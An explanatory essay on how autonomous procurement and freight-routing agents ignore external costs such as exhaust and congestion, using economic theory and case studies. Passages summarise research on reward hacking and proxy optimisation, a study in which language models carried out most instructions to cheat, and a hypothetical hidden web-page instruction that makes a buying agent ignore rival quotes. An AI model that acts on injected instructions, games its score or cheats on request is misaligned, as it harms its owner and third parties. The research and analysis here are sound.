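# How autonomous procurement and logistics agents handle costs that their objectives leave out

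## What buying and logistics agents do, and what an external cost is

A procurement agent is software that finds suppliers, negotiates with them or places orders with little or no human approval of each step. Logistics agents similarly choose carriers, routes and delivery times, or shift stock between warehouses. Each agent has an objective, which is the quantity its owner has built or told it to maximise, such as profit, or minimise, such as purchase cost.

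Owners pick objectives that matter to their own accounts, but a purchase or delivery also affects people who have no part in it. A truck slows the traffic behind it and pollutes the air beside the road, and neither effect appears on the carrier's invoice. Economists call such effects external costs and have argued for about a century over what to do about them. Human buyers impose these costs too, but with an agent, someone writes the objective in advance and the software applies it to thousands of purchases that nobody reviews individually.

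### One purchase, from need to order

Suppose a warehouse has to get twenty pallets to a customer by Thursday and has no truck free. Buying short-notice freight like this was among the first tasks that companies gave to agents. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market*, a Keelvar white paper by Holland, who founded and runs the sourcing-software company, divides such a purchase into six steps: taking in the request, choosing suppliers, inviting them to bid, collecting bids, running rounds of feedback and recommending an award. On Keelvar's platform, each step starts as soon as the previous one ends.

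Intake starts when a person makes a request or a condition in the company's data triggers the process. The agent collects the details a carrier needs to quote (here the weight, the two addresses, the deadline and the contract terms) and opens the bidding only once it has them all. Some products also check the request against company policy at this point. Pactum, whose software negotiates for Walmart, puts that check between intake and the search for suppliers, according to its product page *Indirect procurement Run autonomously*.

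The agent then invites carriers, normally from a list that people have vetted. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, buyers at the Danish shipping group Maersk turn a business unit's needs into minimum requirements and a score, and a supplier with a lower carbon footprint ranks above an otherwise equal one. Walmart's scorecard has weights for quality, service, security, sustainability, cost and other criteria. It is built into the bidding software, so suppliers can see their rank change. The higher the weight on cost, the more a carrier can improve its rank by cutting its price. The score can therefore include factors other than price, but only those the buying firm chooses, at the weights it sets.

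In one Maersk bargaining format, the software hides a target price and answers each quote with a green, amber or red light. Pactum's chatbot uses more information about what the client wants. According to Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, the client first answers questions about its goals for price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, the trade-offs it would accept among them, and the limits it will not cross. The chatbot then offers the supplier choices to learn its preferences, and looks for the deal with the greatest overall value to the client while trying to leave the supplier reasonably satisfied. This calculation includes the client and the supplier but not the people who live along the truck's route.

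The last step is the award and the order, and firms differ on how much a person must approve. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of tool. Assisted tools draft and advise but don't deal with outsiders themselves, semi-autonomous tools can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust prices within limits, and fully autonomous tools close deals end to end within guardrails. Maersk's system is semi-autonomous, because a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart's agents settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. Holland advises setting a spending threshold above which a person must approve the award, keeping a complete record of bids and decisions, and having the software pause when something looks abnormal. In a routine purchase below the threshold, people therefore exercise almost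 all their judgement before the first bid arrives, when they do the vetting and set the weights and limits.

Logistics agents take over when goods need to be moved. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026) describes a scenario in which software on a ship in the Red Sea detects a security threat and reroutes the ship around southern Africa. Within minutes, and without human intervention, the software also moves stock to cover the delay and agrees new delivery dates with customers. The industry wants to operate this way, but most companies are still some way off, which PYMNTS attributes more to organisational barriers than technical ones.

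### How far deployment has gone

In 2026, autonomous agents mostly handle small, routine purchases at large firms, because a buyer's time costs too much to spend negotiating them. Companies normally negotiate only with their major suppliers, which account for about 20% of suppliers and 80% of the budget, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The other suppliers, which buyers call the long tail, get standard terms that they can accept or refuse. Agents make it economical to negotiate with these suppliers too. SAP's *Agentic AI helps automate work, cut costs in procurement* gives office supplies and landscaping as typical examples, and reports that some European customers are starting to leave low-value purchases entirely to agents.

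Walmart is the best-known case. It was already a Pactum client in 2021, when Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told Kahn that the software raised profitability by 2.8% to 6.8% on each supplier deal for large customers like Walmart. Walmart began by having a chatbot renegotiate contracts with small suppliers in one country, then extended it to mid-sized suppliers and more countries. MIT Sloan Management Review reports average savings of 7% to 10%. In return, suppliers got better termination conditions, earlier payment or a chance to sell more. According to Procurement Magazine (2026), Walmart now uses the software to negotiate payment terms and price discounts "at scale". Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* claims more than 50 large companies as customers, $55 billion of spending under management and over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at the manufacturer Honeywell. These are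 the vendor's own figures, and Pactum does not break out how much of the $55 billion an agent negotiated unaided.

Keelvar's numbers are more detailed, though they too come from the seller. Holland reports that agents ran 90% of the sourcing events (rounds of bidding for a purchase) on the platform in the three months to July 2026, up from about 71% in spring 2025. The percentage counts purchases, not money, and covers only firms that chose to buy this kind of software. Agents ran about 15,000 events a month and people ran about 1,700, including the largest and most strategic negotiations. Human-run events have roughly tripled since 2023, so agents have not been taking work away from buyers. According to Holland, agents run competitions for purchases where someone would once have accepted a single quote or let an old rate continue. Half of all events now finish within about two hours.

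Suppliers have started to respond with agents of their own. A carrier encodes its pricing logic once (base rates, surcharges, volume breaks), and its bidding agent then quotes and revises as requests come in. Holland counts 74 events with a supplier-side agent in December 2025, the first month, and 1,420 in July 2026, about 8% of that month's total. July's count was nearly triple June's, so the three-month average of almost 670 is probably a better guide to monthly volume. Holland, who has software to sell, predicts that such events will make up more than half of the total by the end of 2027.

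Outside these platforms, estimates of agent use depend heavily on the survey question. The Hackett Group's *2026 Procurement Agenda and Key Issues Study Results* (2025) found that 56% of procurement organisations had deployed agentic AI, including pilots. Zycus, another software vendor, reports a 2026 study of 240 senior procurement leaders in which 82% were open to agents negotiating purchases for them and 6% already had agents doing so. Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found that only 17% of their organisations were pursuing an immediate, transformational redesign of how they work. These figures are compatible if many firms use agents for tasks such as reading requests or checking documents, but few let them negotiate. BCG's *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, which draws on a survey of more than 200 technology buyers and executives, is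 consistent with this, as it found that internal benefits tend to arrive before commercial benefits with suppliers.

### Private, external and social cost

Suppose two carriers bid to move the twenty pallets, one with an old diesel truck and one with a newer, cleaner truck. Suppose also that someone has managed to put a money value on the harm each truck's exhaust does to people along the route. All the numbers are invented.

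| | Old diesel truck | Newer truck |
|---|---|---|
| Private cost: what the shipper pays | $400 | $430 |
| External cost: harm to people along the route | $70 | $10 |
| Social cost: the two together | $470 | $440 |

The private cost of an action is what the agent's owner pays. The external cost falls on people who neither agreed to the action nor are compensated for it. The social cost is the sum of the two. An agent whose objective is the lowest price picks the diesel truck, which saves its owner $30 and costs the residents an extra $60. The agent has done its job correctly, but its choice raises the social cost by $30.

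In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave the problem its classic form. One person, while serving a second for payment, also harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation. He uses the example of factory smoke, which left townspeople paying for laundry, damage to buildings and extra artificial light. The two contracting parties cannot be relied on to fix this in their contract, because the injured are not party to it, so Pigou turned to the state, which can tax the harmful activity. In the standard version, this tax, called a corrective charge or Pigouvian tax, equals the external cost of one more unit of the activity. If the two carriers owed $70 and $10 and passed the charges on in full, their bids would become $470 and $440, and the same price-minimising agent would pick the newer truck without any change to its objective. The hundredth truck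 on a busy street may do more harm than the first, in which case the right charge rises with the traffic. The charge is meant to stop only the trips that are worth less than their full cost.

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) argues that this description is one-sided because the harm is reciprocal. Sparing the victim harms the other party, so someone has to decide which harm to allow. In Coase's example, a cattle-raiser's herd strays onto a neighbour's crops, and a third steer would destroy an extra $3 worth. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the third steer stays only if it brings in more than $3 above its other costs. If the law does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and refusing $3 costs the cattle-raiser as much as paying it. The herd ends up the same size either way, and the law affects only who is richer. Sometimes the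 victim should give way, as when a farmer clears $2 from a plot where the cattle do $3 of damage that the cattle-raiser must pay for. Both are better off if the cattle-raiser pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the plot unplanted. If the law only compensated the farmer and the two could not bargain, the farmer would keep planting at a combined loss.

The same kind of bargain could in principle settle the choice of truck. The residents would gain $60 from a switch and the shipper would want at least $30 to make it, so there is room for a deal. If the newer truck had cost $480, there would have been no room for one, and the diesel truck would have been the better choice even counting its exhaust. But this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase calls "very unrealistic". Somebody has to find the other parties, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that people keep to it.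 If 6,000 residents share the $60, each has one cent at stake, which is too little to be worth negotiating over. The deal does not happen, and the starting allocation of legal rights then affects which truck runs. For smoke that reaches vast numbers of people, Coase names direct government regulation as one alternative. Automated negotiation might someday lower the cost of bargaining enough to make more of these deals possible, though the residents would need agents as well as the shipper.

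### Dirty air and a lost contract

The carrier that loses the bidding is also worse off without having agreed to it, but its loss is not an external cost in the sense above. It is a price effect on others, which is a loss that reaches someone only through market prices or lost sales. Economists also call this a pecuniary externality. Readers may resist the distinction because a lost contract can hurt one small haulier far more than a truck's exhaust hurts any one resident.

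Pigou called it a fallacy to argue that society should count such losses. Suppose a carrier has been hauling a load for $500 and spends $450 on fuel and wages each time, which leaves $50 towards the cost of its trucks. A newcomer can win the job only by bidding below $450, because the old carrier would match any higher bid rather than leave a truck idle. Suppose the newcomer bids $445, which is its full cost. The old carrier loses $50 and the shipper saves $55, so the shipper's gain more than offsets the carrier's loss. In the diesel truck example, the shipper saved $30 and the residents lost $60, so half of the residents' loss was not offset by a gain to anyone else.

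A quick way to tell an external cost from a price effect is to check whether the injured party can still produce as much as before from the same inputs. *A Tale of Two Externalities* compares a winery with a McDonald's. Pollution damages the winery's grapes, so the winery gets less wine from the same inputs, which makes the pollution an external cost. The McDonald's loses profit when a Burger King opens in town, but it can still make as many burgers, so the new restaurant has only a price effect. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) treats external costs like the pollution as a cause of market failure, and price effects like the restaurant's as another name for the general interdependence of markets.

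Pigou considered a reasonable objection to his view, which is that firms may hesitate to build expensive equipment if new methods can wipe out its earnings at short notice. He granted this but answered that protecting old equipment keeps worse methods in use and slows invention, since people improve on the best methods mainly by watching them at work. By that reasoning, towns were wrong to hold back electric lighting to protect their gasworks.

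The argument has limits. It concerns the total and leaves open whether a haulier who goes out of business deserves help. It also depends on competition. When sellers push a price above the competitive level, some buyers who would have covered the cost of the goods go without, and nobody gains what they lose. Finally, it depends on each carrier's costs being complete. The newcomer may be able to bid $445 because it is better organised, or because its trucks have worn-out exhaust filters and do $30 more harm per trip than the old carrier's, and the agent receives the same bid either way. In the second case, counting the extra harm, the job costs $475 against the old carrier's $450, so the switch that saved the shipper $55 has left everyone together $25 worse off.

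## How a cost drops out of an agent's objective

The problem with the newcomer's bid can arise in any choice an agent makes, such as a carrier, a route or a delivery hour. Let x be the choice, c(x) its private cost and e(x) its external cost. The agent looks for the x with the lowest c(x), while society does best at the x with the lowest c(x) + e(x).

The option with the lowest counted cost is often also the one with the lowest total cost. A shorter route usually burns less fuel and produces less exhaust, so an agent that counts only the fuel bill also reduces the exhaust that neighbours breathe. The omitted cost matters when including it would change how the options rank.

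### A truck offer and a rail offer

Suppose an agent has two offers for a shipment, again with invented numbers.

| | Offer A: truck | Offer B: rail |
|---|---|---|
| Private cost, c | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| External cost, e | $300 | $80 |
| Social cost, c + e | $1,300 | $1,180 |
| Total if the agent counts 40% of e | $1,120 | $1,132 |
| Total if the agent counts 50% of e | $1,150 | $1,140 |

An agent that ignores external costs picks the truck over rail, which saves its owner $100 per shipment but costs other people $220 more. Over 10,000 such shipments, the owner saves $1 million and other people lose $2.2 million.

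If the agent counts a fraction w of the external cost, it switches to rail when 1,000 + 300w exceeds 1,100 + 80w, which happens when w is above 100/220, or about 45%. The owner therefore doesn't need a very accurate estimate of the harm. An agent that gave the estimate full weight would still choose rail if the estimate captured only half the harm. At a weight of 20%, however, none of the 10,000 shipments would switch to rail.

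Even a small weight on the harm helps when x is a quantity that the agent can adjust gradually. Suppose a truck's trip costs its owner least at 60 miles per hour, and the extra cost in dollars at any other speed is the square of the difference from 60. Each extra mile per hour also does $4 of harm to others. Slowing to 59 costs the owner $1 and saves others $4. Slowing to 58 costs another $3 and saves another $4. The next step would cost $5, so 58 minimizes the combined cost. Even a 25% weight on the harm would slow the truck by half a mile per hour, because the owner's cost curve is flat at its lowest point and the first small reduction in speed costs very little.

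### Why e(x) is missing

The simplest reason is that nobody has measured the harm, so the agent has no e(x) to read.

A cost can also drop out of an agent's objective even when it has been measured, because the agent's owner does not pay it. A shipper that knows the truck does $220 more harm than rail still has to pay $100 extra to use rail, while a competitor that ignores the harm keeps the $100. Better measurement does not fix this, and neither does a more faithful agent, since an agent that did exactly what the shipper wanted would still book the truck.

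Some harm appears only when many agents make the same choice. A yard that unloads forty trucks an hour can usually take one more at 8 a.m. without delaying anyone. But if sixty firms run similar software and each books a truck for 8 a.m. because it is the cheapest slot, twenty trucks wait. An owner who tests one agent alone won't find this harm. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a paper about reliance on AI for thinking, formalizes this problem by having each decision-maker take the total risk as given and so ignore what its own choice adds. Agents may also bunch more than people do. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents built on language models concentrated their trade on fewer sellers than human players did in the same market experiment.

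Finally, a cost may drop out because a human buyer or dispatcher took it into account without being asked. Suppose a dispatcher keeps trucks away from a school at three in the afternoon, but the firm has never written this down. When the firm replaces the dispatcher with software, it gives the software only the written goal, and trucks may start passing the school at that hour.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

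Economists studied the measurement problem long before anyone bought freight with software. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speech.

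In the model, attending to one duty makes it harder to attend to the others, so a bonus for one duty draws effort away from the rest. If the measurements have no noise, the best bonus for the measured duty equals its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour of test practice is worth $10 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth $12 an hour. The best bonus is then $4 an hour, which is the $10 value of the practice minus the $6 value of the lost teaching.

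The paper's result on home renovation is more extreme. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. The contractor finds an hour spent on speed as tiring as an hour spent on care, so even a small bonus for speed shifts all of the contractor's attention to speed. A fixed fee is better because the model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, and a contractor who gains nothing from either speed or care is willing to divide the work as the homeowner asks.

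A price-minimising agent is like a contractor paid entirely by bonus, but the fixed fee is hard to apply to it. A contractor on a fixed fee may still be willing to work, whereas an ordinary optimisation program with no reward for low cost has nothing left to optimise. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting what the worker may do, which employers rely on when they cannot measure performance well. A shipper can do the same with an agent, barring it from using certain vehicles or delivery hours without putting a value on the harm they do.

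Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same theory to AI. In their model, an agent may partly absorb its principal's wider goals in training. A fraction λ of its behaviour follows the score it receives, and the rest follows those goals. Anything the score leaves out therefore gets only 1 − λ of its proper weight, and the agent puts too little effort into it. Suppose the owner in the freight example valued other people's losses dollar for dollar but scored the agent on price alone. The agent would choose rail only if 1 − λ were above 45%, that is, if the score drove less than about 55% of its behaviour.

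Wang and Huang point out that developers can often inspect an AI's reward model, whereas employers cannot inspect a worker's motives, so developers can estimate these distortions before deployment. The estimate also requires the true weights, which Wang and Huang would get from experts or users. For external costs, it matters who is asked, because a survey of shippers would not show how much the people beside the road value clean air.

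The paper also proves that as an agent gets more tools, the share of relevant behaviour an evaluation covers falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The proof assumes that a fixed share of pairs can go wrong in a way specific to that pair. This is a reasonable warning for an agent that searches, negotiates, books and reroutes. But the proof counts gaps without weighting them by harm, and a firm could prevent most of the damage by covering the few largest external costs, even if its evaluation covered a small share of the total.

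### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function to a contract. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have such gaps because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some facts. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook side effects, decide that covering another case isn't worthwhile, or want something that no known technique can teach. They may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more.

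In the paper's main example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A human mover paid by the box would walk around the vase, because she knows that she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Law and custom thus protect the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need some way to consult these outside norms. They doubt that designers can just write the norms in, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the mover should probably hurry and let the vase break.

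One standard remedy for an incomplete contract is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of its decisions. The AI version is to reward a system for broad results as well as its narrow task. A program that tags photographs might also earn reward for the size of the network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. This would account for harms that eventually hurt the company. A freight agent rewarded for its owner's long-run profit might avoid a carrier whose accidents make the news, but it would still have no reason to avoid exhaust that residents never trace to the shipper.

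### How far an optimiser can push an omitted value

These arguments show that an agent neglects what its objective omits, but not how bad the result can get. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) answer that question for a simplified world. A person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's proxy objective includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

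If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise something its objective counts. The paper illustrates the model with a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts may add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.

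According to the main theorem, for any level of well-being, however bad, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person at or below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem requires that, for any given level, the set of possible states at least that good be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further gain in a counted attribute is worth less while the sacrifice behind it keeps growing.

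Freight meets these conditions only in part. If the agent can only choose between two offers, the harm stops at $300 a shipment however hard it optimises. The harm can go higher if the agent can also ask for older vehicles, tighter deadlines and longer shifts, each for a few dollars off. Exhaust standards and limits on driving hours then act as the floors, and the theorem implies that the agent will tend to push carriers down to them. The amount of damage depends on how strict those legal limits are.

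Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that requiring the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its present level would prevent the decline, because any gain on a suitable proxy would then be a real gain. This is hard to do because the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. The result also depends on the starting point. A shipper that now uses rail would have to refuse the truck, but one that already uses trucks could keep doing $300 of harm.

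The person can also revise the objective often, each time naming the attributes where a unit of resources currently does the most good. This is guaranteed to improve the outcome if the robot changes the world slowly relative to the revisions and reduces omitted attributes only when doing so increases an attribute in the objective. Without the second condition, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. In the model, revising the objective often while holding the omitted attributes fixed leads to the best possible outcome.

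External costs fall on people who don't control the agent's objective. Residents who breathe the exhaust from a freight agent's trucks can't change what the agent optimizes for, because its owner controls that. Even daily reviews of the objective would not help the residents if the owner is happy with the results.

### Would a human buyer do better?

A clerk told to find the cheapest carrier will normally book the truck too. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that when unethical conduct such as child labour cuts costs, competition lowers prices and incomes, so business owners become less willing to pay for ethical conduct. In the long run, he adds, competition may improve ethics by making people richer. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the short-run effect for most suppliers who care about consequences, but find that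 intense competition may lower the standards of the most ethical ones. Delegation between people can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people who could choose an agent to divide money for them tended to choose one who would give little away.

A human agent may still refuse an order. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using die rolls that people could misreport for money and a tax on earnings that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task.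 These models are now several generations old. A clerk would probably object to booking a cheap truck less often than the human agents refused to cheat, because booking one is legal and ordinary, unlike cheating.

The study's findings about people who delegate should last longer, because they do not depend on how good the model is. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a simple program. Honesty fell to about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A manager who would never write an instruction to send old trucks past a school may be comfortable telling an agent to "minimise cost". But the collective-risk study found that delegating decisions to artificial agents made behaviour more cooperative in a game where a group had to avert a shared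 loss.

Speed and scale make an agent's mistakes more expensive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a procurement agent that reads a vendor's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent then overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would make one bad order. Most of the loss falls on the agent's owner, who has good reason to find and stop it. If the forty orders had been cheap for the owner but harmful to others, the monthly review might have recorded them as savings.

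The same repetition can also benefit the public. Suppose human buyers, out of habit or conscience, choose rail for three in ten of the 10,000 shipments. Compared with using trucks every time, they spare others $660,000 and cost their employers $300,000. An agent with no external-cost term always chooses trucks and spares others nothing. An agent that counts half the external cost chooses rail every time, which spares others $2.2 million and costs the owner $1 million. Replacing the human buyers with an agent therefore leaves others worse off unless its objective includes a large enough external-cost term, in which case they are much better off.

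Adding a term to an objective is easier with software than with a workforce, but the term has to be specific. Köbis and colleagues found that an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the user's own instructions, did more to stop cheating than a general reminder about fairness. Owners also need a reason to add the term. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments in which human experts sold services to customers who could not judge what they needed. The experts could let a language model set prices and choose treatments, and many told it to pursue the joint benefit of both sides. When customers could see that instruction, they favoured those experts, and the market did better than one with humans alone. These gains disappeared when the instruction was hidden. The people a freight agent harms are usually not its owner's customers, so disclosure alone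 would give the owner a weaker incentive than it gave these experts.

Software can also keep a fuller record than a clerk can remember, which should make harm easier to trace. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that liability depends on such a record, because a harmful order can have several joint causes, including the web page, the model, the authority the firm granted and the gap between reviews. At present the record rarely reaches the people harmed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the agent artifacts it examined, but those third parties seldom received notice, a reference number for the action or a way to challenge it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends another company's service millions of queries an hour, slowing it for everyone else. That company can see the traffic but cannot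 tell whose account is behind it.

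## Routing and freight: congestion and emissions

The trucks queuing for the 8 a.m. unloading slot were a small example of congestion. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, describes a driver choosing between a direct but crowded freeway and a slower, uncongested back road. A driver who joins the freeway delays each of the others by only a few seconds, but the total delay is substantial because there are so many of them.

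A route-planning agent normally makes this choice as the driver would, by looking for the quickest or cheapest route for its own vehicle.

### Two roads and a toll

An example that goes back to Pigou shows how much time this can waste. Every morning, 1,000 drivers travel from one town to another by one of two roads. The long road is wide and always takes 60 minutes. The short road is narrow, and its travel time is 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. It takes 6 minutes with 100 drivers and 60 minutes with all 1,000.

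If each driver picks the faster road, everyone ends up on the short one. As long as anyone is still on the long road, which takes 60 minutes, the short road takes less, so that person gains by switching. Once all 1,000 drivers are on the short road, it also takes 60 minutes and saves nobody any time.

Sending 500 drivers along each road would be better. Drivers on the long road would still take 60 minutes, but drivers on the short road would take 30, for an average of 45. No other split has a lower average. Each extra driver on the short road adds 3.6 seconds to the trip of everyone else there. When 500 drivers are already on it, one more drives for 30 minutes and adds a total of 30 minutes to the others' trips, which together equal the 60 minutes the long road takes. Moving drivers to the short road therefore reduces total travel time until 500 are on it and increases the total after that.

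The same calculation works for any road. If l(x) is the travel time when a share x of drivers use the road, an extra driver travels for l(x) and delays the others by x · l′(x), where l′(x) is how fast the travel time rises with traffic. On the short road, l(x) is 60x minutes and l′(x) is 60, so at x = ½ the delay to others is 30 minutes. The right corrective toll is therefore worth 30 minutes of a driver's time. Added to the 30-minute drive, it makes the short road equivalent to the 60-minute long road, so the even split holds.

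The toll makes no driver better off until somebody spends the revenue. Drivers on the long road still take 60 minutes, and drivers on the short road pay a toll equal to the value of the time they save. The whole benefit is the revenue, which is worth 30 minutes from each of the 500 drivers who pay the toll, or 15 minutes per driver across all 1,000. This may be one reason drivers resist congestion charges.

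The choice of route also depends on who owns the vehicles. A company that owned all 1,000 would choose the even split without a toll, because all the delay would fall on its own fleet. A company that owned only 50 would count little of the delay it causes. When every vehicle takes the short road, each of the company's trucks adds about 60 minutes of delay in total to other vehicles, and only about 3 of those minutes fall on the company's other trucks.

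In this example, selfish routing takes 4/3 (60/45) of the best possible time. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any size, provided that the travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the total traffic.

Without the linear condition, there is no limit to how much longer selfish routing can take than the best split. Real roads can absorb some traffic with little delay and then slow down sharply, which a curve such as 60x⁴ matches better than a straight line. If the short road follows that curve, every driver still takes it and the trip lasts 60 minutes. The best split puts about two thirds of the drivers there and averages 28 minutes, so selfish routing takes more than twice as long as necessary. Roughgarden and Tardos proved a weaker guarantee for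 such cases: the total travel time under selfish routing is no more than the best routing would need for twice as much traffic.

In Braess's paradox, a new road makes every trip longer. Suppose two routes connect a pair of towns, and each has one wide stretch that always takes 60 minutes and one narrow stretch that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it. Drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 60 + 30 = 90 minutes. Then a new shortcut, which takes no time to drive, links the two narrow stretches. Each driver does better by using both narrow stretches and skipping the wide ones, but when everyone does this, the trip takes 60 + 60 = 120 minutes. No driver can shorten the trip by switching alone, because a route with a wide stretch also takes 120 minutes.

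### Navigation apps and local streets

A navigation app can have the same effect as a new road, because it shows drivers shortcuts through side streets that carried little through-traffic when only locals knew about them. Apps also bring traffic closer to the selfish outcome in the two-road example, because that outcome requires drivers to know how long each route will take.

As *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) points out, most route guidance looks for the user's fastest route, which can mean leaving the highway for local streets to save a few minutes. These streets were often not built for the extra traffic. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists consequences for residents, such as noise, pollution, traffic jams, danger outside schools and slower access to hospitals. Local authorities also have to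 pay for unplanned road repairs.

The evidence that this happens is better than the evidence on how much harm it does. The course paper relies on newspaper reports, including a 2017 New York Times article, for the effects on neighbourhoods. Academic studies mostly use models. According to the 2021 review, most of them simulate a single corridor or a small network, raise the percentage of drivers who use an app, and find that congestion rises too. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), for example, models two routes of limited capacity, with some drivers following an app's live recommendations, and treats longer total travel time as a well-known result of such models.

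Small models can show that a harm is possible, but not how large it would be in a real city. Rerouting could also reduce total travel time if drivers leave a jammed highway for an empty street that can take the extra cars, because the remaining highway traffic would move faster. The street's residents would still be worse off, but a study that measured only travel time would record an improvement.

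### Ride-hailing in San Francisco

Companies such as Uber and Lyft argued that ride-hailing would reduce congestion because passengers would share rides, use the cars to reach train stations and give up cars of their own. In *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) tested this claim for San Francisco by comparing 2010, when ride-hailing was negligible, with 2016. Some of the researchers worked for the county's transportation authority.

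Much else changed in those six years. The number of jobs in the city rose from 545,000 to 703,000, for example, and the population from 805,000 to 876,000. The researchers therefore used the city's travel model, which planners had calibrated to 2010 and which contained no ride-hailing. They ran it with the actual population, jobs and road network of 2016 to estimate what traffic would have been without ride-hailing. They then compared that estimate with GPS speed data for about 1,450 stretches of road at five times of day.

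Researchers tracked ride-hailing cars for six weeks using data from the two largest companies' apps, which showed the position of every free car at five-second intervals. A car disappeared from the data when it picked up a passenger and reappeared when it dropped the passenger off.

| Average weekday | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing (estimate) | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.92 million | 5.28 million | 5.56 million |
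| Hours of delay | 64,900 | 79,400 | 105,400 |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |

Delay rose by 62%. Without ride-hailing it would have risen by an estimated 22%, so the new services account for almost two thirds of the increase. They added only about 5% to the miles driven but about 33% to the delay, partly because many of the extra cars were on streets that were already busy, where delay rises steeply with traffic, as in the two-road example. Stops to pick up and drop off passengers also added delay. A passenger takes about a minute to get in or out, but on major streets each stop disrupted the kerb lane for about 145 seconds, because traffic needs time to recover after the car leaves.

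The study also directly tests the companies' argument. If ride-hailing only replaced other car trips, an extra ride-hailing car would leave the number of vehicles on the road unchanged. Erhardt and colleagues estimated that each one replaced 0.31 other vehicles, so it added about 0.69 vehicles to the road. Car ownership did not fall either, going from 1.08 to 1.10 cars per household.

Uber's representatives objected that growth in freight deliveries or tourism might be the real cause. The researchers answer the tourism objection well. Visitor numbers rose by 22%, but this would have added at most 1% to trips within the city, many of them on foot or by public transport, whereas ride-hailing made up 15% of vehicle trips there. Their answer on freight is weaker, because the travel model includes the truck traffic that comes with more jobs but not a shift from shops to online orders, which they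 had no data to measure. They point out that vans could explain the result only if van traffic had grown on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hailing. That is possible downtown but unlikely across the whole network.

By contrast, Li and colleagues found that congestion in American urban areas fell after Uber arrived. Erhardt and colleagues reply that this study recorded only the year Uber entered each area and measured congestion across whole metropolitan areas, which could hide a large effect in the centre. They accept that their own result may not apply to smaller or less dense cities.

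The study measures the service as a whole and does not isolate the effect of the software that matches cars to passengers. An equally large fleet of ordinary taxis would presumably have blocked the same streets. The software contributed by making so large a fleet practical.

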